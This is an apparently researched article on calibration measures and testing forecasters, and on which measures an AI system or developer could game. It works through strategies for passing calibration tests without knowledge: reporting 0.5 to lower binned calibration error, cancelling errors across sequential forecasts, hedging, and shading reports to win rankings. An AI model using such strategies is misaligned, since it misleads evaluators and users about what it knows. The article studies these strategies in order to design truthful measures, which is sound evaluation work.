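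Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all non-experts, regardless of their beliefs. If experts couldn't learn, such a contract wouldn't deter any non-experts. The payment depends on a single outcome, but the tester has to know how much an expert can learn, and at what cost, to set the terms. The result also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected payment.

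*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* argues that a decision maker may not need to separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones, because forecasts that improve the decision may be valuable whoever provides them. It cites James Hannan's theorem that a decision maker with a finite number of sources can, in the long run, do as well on average as by following the best one.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

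None of these papers applies its theorems to AI evaluation, so the conclusions below are inferences from their assumptions.

Sandroni's assumptions can all hold when a system forecasts public events one at a time and sees each outcome before the next forecast. The developer knows the rule for passing, the system can randomise, and the evaluator may want to accept correct forecasts whatever process generates the events. A pass on calibration alone then isn't evidence that the system knows anything about the events. The developer wouldn't have to retrain the system, because ordinary software could adjust its forecasts before the evaluator sees them. Drawing the calibration test at random from a list wouldn't prevent the system from passing without knowledge.

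Requiring the system to beat a benchmark by a wide margin would make the test harder to pass without knowledge. In Pomatto's example, the ignorant forecaster beats the benchmark by a factor of only 1,024/1,023. If the observed outcomes have to be at least 20 times as probable under the forecast as under the benchmark, no ignorant strategy can guarantee more than a 5% chance of passing. When the benchmark generates the outcomes, the ratio of the two probabilities averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that the test no longer passes every system with correct forecasts, because it will fail one whose forecasts are close to the benchmark.

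A fixed batch of secret items breaks other assumptions. The system gives one probability per item without seeing any outcomes, so it can't use the strategy for passing the calibration test, which requires correcting later forecasts. It also can't announce an arbitrary process, because separate probabilities don't describe how the items depend on each other. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether all the statements in a batch are true or all are false. The right probability for each is 50%, but the share of true statements will be 0% or 100%, so a calibration test would fail even an informed system.

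When questions are given as a batch, an evaluator can set a calibration test that no strategy is sure to pass without knowledge of the answers. Suppose a batch has 100 secret yes-or-no questions, and a system passes if its average stated probability of "yes" is within five points of the true share of "yes" answers. That share could be 0%, 11%, 22% and so on up to 99%. These ten values are 11 points apart, so any stated average is close enough to at most one of them, and no strategy without knowledge can guarantee more than a 10% chance of passing. This is the worst case, though. If the question writers made half the right answers "yes", as a developer might guess, a system that always says 50% will pass.

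Secrecy gives even less protection when a system states its confidence in its own answers. The theorems assume that the forecaster doesn't influence the outcomes, but here the system's choice of answer helps determine whether it is right. On 500 true-or-false questions, a system could answer each by a fair coin toss and report 50% confidence. Its accuracy would be within five points of 50% more than 97% of the time, whatever the secret answers are. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would pass it. The Brier score, a truthful measure, would show that the system had demonstrated no knowledge, because it would be 0.25, the same as for always forecasting 50%.

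## Calibration measures that reward misreporting, and scores that do not

A system that knows the true probabilities can sometimes get a better calibration score by reporting something else. Suppose a system forecasts ten independent events, five with probability 0.4 and five with probability 0.6, and knows which are which. The evaluator uses the *binned calibration error*, often published as the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the forecasts into narrow bins and averages the gap between forecasts and outcomes:

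Σ_b (n_b/n) |f_b − o_b|,

where bin b contains n_b of the n forecasts, f_b is their average, and o_b is the share of their events that happened.

A truthful system makes five forecasts of 0.4, which fall in one bin, and five of 0.6, which fall in another. In each bin, the share of events that happen is on average 0.166 away from the forecast. If the system instead reports 0.5 for everything, all ten forecasts fall in one bin, and the average gap drops to 0.120.

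| Report | Expected binned calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.166 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0.120 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0.145 | 0.26 |

The truthful forecasts have no bias, so their calibration error comes entirely from chance. Pooling the events reduces it, because a surplus in one group can offset a shortfall in the other. The Brier score compares each forecast with its own outcome, so pooling doesn't help. If an event has probability p and the system reports r, the expected score is

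p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Reporting 0.5 therefore adds 0.1², or 0.01, for every event.

Reporting 0.6 for all ten events also gives a lower calibration error than reporting the true probabilities, although only half of the events are expected to happen. With many more events, the ten-point bias would outweigh the noise, and reporting 0.6 would give a higher error than the true probabilities. Reporting 0.5 would keep its advantage at any sample size because it is calibrated but less informative.

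*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every forecast in a batch with the batch's average never increases the binned calibration error, whatever the outcomes. The same holds for several other common measures. A developer could therefore improve a system's calibration score without knowing any of the answers.

### What a proper score leaves out

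A *proper scoring rule* is a loss for a single forecast whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Examples include the Brier score and the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which underlies the ELPD. Averaging a proper score over many forecasts gives a truthful measure.

A proper score depends on both calibration and how much the forecaster knows. A forecaster who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecasts events whose true probabilities are 10% and 90%, in equal numbers, but reports 20% and 80%. This forecaster is miscalibrated but has a lower, and so better, Brier score of 0.10. An evaluator who wants to know whether users can take the stated probabilities literally needs a different measure.

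A calibration measure should be *complete*, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's average error goes to zero as the data grow, and *sound*, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's does not. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that existing calibration measures were complete and sound but far from truthful, while proper scores were truthful and sound but not complete.

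Their definition of soundness is fairly weak because it covers only forecasts that are certain and always wrong, and constant forecasts of the wrong probability. Hartline and colleagues require the error to stay above zero for every miscalibrated forecaster.

### Forecasts made in sequence

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can use later forecasts to cancel earlier errors. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with blocks of three events: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about four, so the forecasts of 50% look about four percentage points off.

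A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin. If it lands heads, the forecaster then says 50% for the event that never happens, and if it lands tails, for the event that always happens. Either way, exactly half of the events forecast at 50% happen, so the calibration error is zero, but the Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

The proposed remedy is *random subsampling*. The evaluator computes the calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts, where each forecast has a 50% chance of inclusion, and the final measure averages this error over all possible subsets. It uses the *smooth calibration error*, which treats nearby forecasts almost alike instead of putting them in separate bins.

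In the example, the errors in a strategic pair of forecasts cancel only if the subset contains both forecasts. Half the time it contains just one, and the pair contributes an error of one half in either direction. A truthful forecast of the coin is also in the subset half the time, and it contributes the same error when it is. The two strategies therefore have the same expected score.

In general, the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a constant times the lowest error any strategy can achieve. This limits the gain from misreporting but doesn't eliminate it, and a forecaster without knowledge can still keep the error low.

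### Protecting people who act on forecasts

*U-calibration*, which Bobby Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a decision-maker could lose by trusting the forecasts. It compares the forecaster's total loss with that of the best constant forecast in hindsight, and takes the largest difference over all proper scoring rules with losses between −1 and 1. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) identifies two reasons why U-calibration rewards misreporting, even with random subsampling.

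One form of misreporting is *hedging*, or exaggerating uncertainty. Suppose there are 1,000 events with probability 0.4 and 1,000 with probability 0.6. If 42% of the less likely events happen, a person who bets only when the forecast exceeds 41% will be wrong to skip those events after truthful forecasts of 40%. A constant forecast of 50% would have served this person better, so the truthful forecaster gets a penalty. A forecaster who says 45% and 55% instead gets a penalty only if more than 45% of the less likely events happen or fewer than 55% of the more likely ones do. Each of these outcomes has a probability below 1 in 1,000.

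The other reason is *discontinuity*, meaning that a tiny change in a forecast can reverse a decision. In an invented example, a coin's true probability of heads starts at 50%, then rises after each heads and falls after each tails. The first change is half a percentage point, and each later change is half the size of the one before. If the coin lands heads, tails and heads, the truthful forecasts are 50%, 50.5% and 50.25%. A person who bets on heads when the forecast is above 50.3%, and on tails otherwise, loses all three bets. However long the sequence, there is a threshold at which the bettor loses every bet. A forecaster who always said 50% would have a far lower U-calibration error than the truthful one.

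Qiao and Zhao prove that when forecasts are made in sequence, no calibration measure can protect every decision-maker, give a small error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coin flips, and be truthful.

The conflict largely disappears under *smoothing*, the assumption that a little random noise affects each event's true probability. The probabilities can then no longer follow such a finely arranged pattern. Qiao and Zhao's alternative to U-calibration is the *step calibration error*,

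max over α of | Σ (xₜ − pₜ) |, summing over all forecasts pₜ ≤ α,

where xₜ is the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Hedging now has a cost. In the example with 2,000 events, forecasts of 45% for the 1,000 less likely events produce a total error of about 50, while the error of truthful forecasts for the same events has a standard deviation of only 15.5.

With random subsampling and smoothing, this measure is truthful up to a factor that grows slowly as the noise shrinks, plus a small term. For independent events, it is truthful up to a constant factor even without smoothing. An evaluator can't create smoothing by adding noise to the forecasts, because the smoothing assumption is about the events.

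### A perfectly truthful measure for a batch

In August 2025, Hartline and colleagues introduced the first complete, sound and perfectly truthful calibration measure for forecasts made in a batch, before any outcomes are known.

Hartline and colleagues start from how ordinary measures weight bins. With squared gaps, as in the calibration test of the previous section, each bin in the ten-event example adds 0.24/10, or 0.024, to the expected error of truthful forecasts, however many forecasts it contains. Two bins therefore add twice as much expected error as one, and the system can lower its expected error by merging them. Hartline and colleagues stop dividing by the size of each bin, so the noise depends only on the events, not on how the forecasts group them.

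Their measure, the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB), works as follows:

1. Pick a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, and separate the forecasts below q from the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result over all values of q.

For reports r, outcomes y and true probabilities p, the theorem is

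E[ATB(r, y)] = ATB(r, p) + (1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The proof uses the fact that the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. The first term on the right is never negative and is zero for truthful reports. The second term doesn't depend on the reports, so no misreport can lower the expected error.

In the ten-event example, the expected ATB is 0.024 for reporting truthfully, 0.024 for reporting 0.5 and 0.034 for reporting 0.6. The first two tie because the system knows that there are exactly five events of each kind, so the errors from reporting 0.5 cancel. If each event were equally likely to be of either kind, and the system had to choose its reporting rule in advance, the expected ATB would be 0.024 for reporting truthfully and 0.025 for always reporting 0.5. Hartline and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is the only optimal rule in this second case.

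The moving boundary detects errors that go in opposite directions. Suppose the system reports 0.3 instead of 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 0.6. With a single bin, these errors would cancel, but the boundary separates them 40% of the time, which raises the expected ATB from 0.024 to 0.026.

The theorem requires independent outcomes. Suppose the ten events are instead five statements and their negations, so that exactly one of each pair is true. Always reporting 0.5 gives an ATB of exactly zero, while truthful reporting gives 0.0048 on average. An evaluator should therefore keep only one item from each such pair.

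### When the measure changes the ranking

Hartline and colleagues did not test their measure on trained systems. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to several classes and ran experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained nine image classifiers and saved versions of each during training. They adjusted every version with temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, then measured calibration on 5,000 test images.

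With the conventional measures, changing the number of bins could reverse the relationship between accuracy and calibration. With some numbers of bins, more accurate versions looked worse calibrated late in training. An analyst could therefore favour one system over another by choosing the number of bins. With the truthful measures, rankings were much more stable, and more accurate versions continued to have lower calibration errors.

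The measures may have ranked the classifiers stably without ranking them by calibration. For a calibrated system, the expected error on Lu and colleagues' measures equals a proper score divided by the number of items. ATB has the same property. The values of 0.024 and 0.025 above, for example, are Brier scores divided by ten. These measures therefore mostly rank well-calibrated systems by how informative their forecasts are. Subtracting a noise estimate computed from the reported probabilities wouldn't help, because it would reward systems for reporting probabilities near 50%.

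Lu and colleagues also studied *confidence calibration*, which considers only the probability that a system gives to its chosen answer. Even a squared measure without division by bin size can reward bad answers in this setting. Suppose a system can choose between an answer with a 50% chance of being right and one with a 5% chance, and reports its confidence honestly. The noise term is 0.25 for the better answer and 0.0475 for the worse one. The researchers' correction adds the probability of being wrong, which raises the totals to 0.75 and 0.9975, so the better answer now gets the lower, more favorable total.

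These experiments don't show how rankings of language models would change. Lu and colleagues warn that their ranking guarantees may fail for language models that are badly calibrated because of later training.

### What a calibrated forecaster can withhold

A truthful measure removes the gain from misreporting only for a forecaster who cares about the score alone. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an informed forecaster who also benefits from what people do with the forecasts. A decision-maker follows a sequence of forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test, and the penalty for failing is high enough that the forecaster avoids failing.

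They prove that, in the long run, such a forecaster can blur the true probabilities but not sharpen them. Suppose each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 80%. Truthful forecasts of rain are then 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster can mix these cases to produce calibrated forecasts of 60% and 40%, but forecasts of 100% and 0% will eventually fail.

In another example, a financial platform knows each day whether the chance of a rising market is 5% or 95%, which are equally likely. Vague forecasts keep users on the platform longer, and precise ones improve its reputation. For some values of these two benefits, its best strategy is to announce 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% with probability 8/9 and 85% with probability 1/9. When the true chance is 95%, it reverses these probabilities. The market then rises on (8/9) × 5% +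 (1/9) × 95% = 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, so the platform passes a calibration test. Its Brier score is 0.1275, worse than the 0.0475 it would get by reporting the true chances, but an evaluator would notice this only if they knew a better score was possible.

When a process has stable long-run statistics, the forecaster's highest payoff equals the value of a *Bayesian persuasion* problem. There, an informed party publicly commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and the other party interprets each message knowing that rule. Under the calibration test, the forecaster can therefore get the same payoff without a public commitment.

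A decision-maker who learns from experience may do no better. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, the forecaster uses two labels, "low" and "high", correctly for the first half of the game and then swaps them. The decision-maker chooses actions based on how well they did after each label in the past, and adapts too slowly to the swap. The forecaster's average payoff is 28/11 (about 2.5), compared with 2 under the calibration test.

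### Choosing a score for ranking or training

Training a system to minimise binned calibration error rewards it for merging forecasts. In the ten-event example, this would push forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 towards 0.5, while training on the Brier score would push them back towards the true probabilities. A proper score is therefore safer for training and for ranking systems on the same items. An evaluator can also report a truthful calibration measure, using ATB for a batch of independent items and a subsampled measure for forecasts made in sequence.

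Under a proper score, honest reporting gives the best expected score, but it may not give the best chance of ranking first, which a developer may care about more. Suppose two systems both put the probability of an event at 0.6, but only one reports 0.6. The other can report 0.61 and win whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. An evaluator can weaken this incentive by using many events and publishing the scores with their uncertainty, not just the winner.
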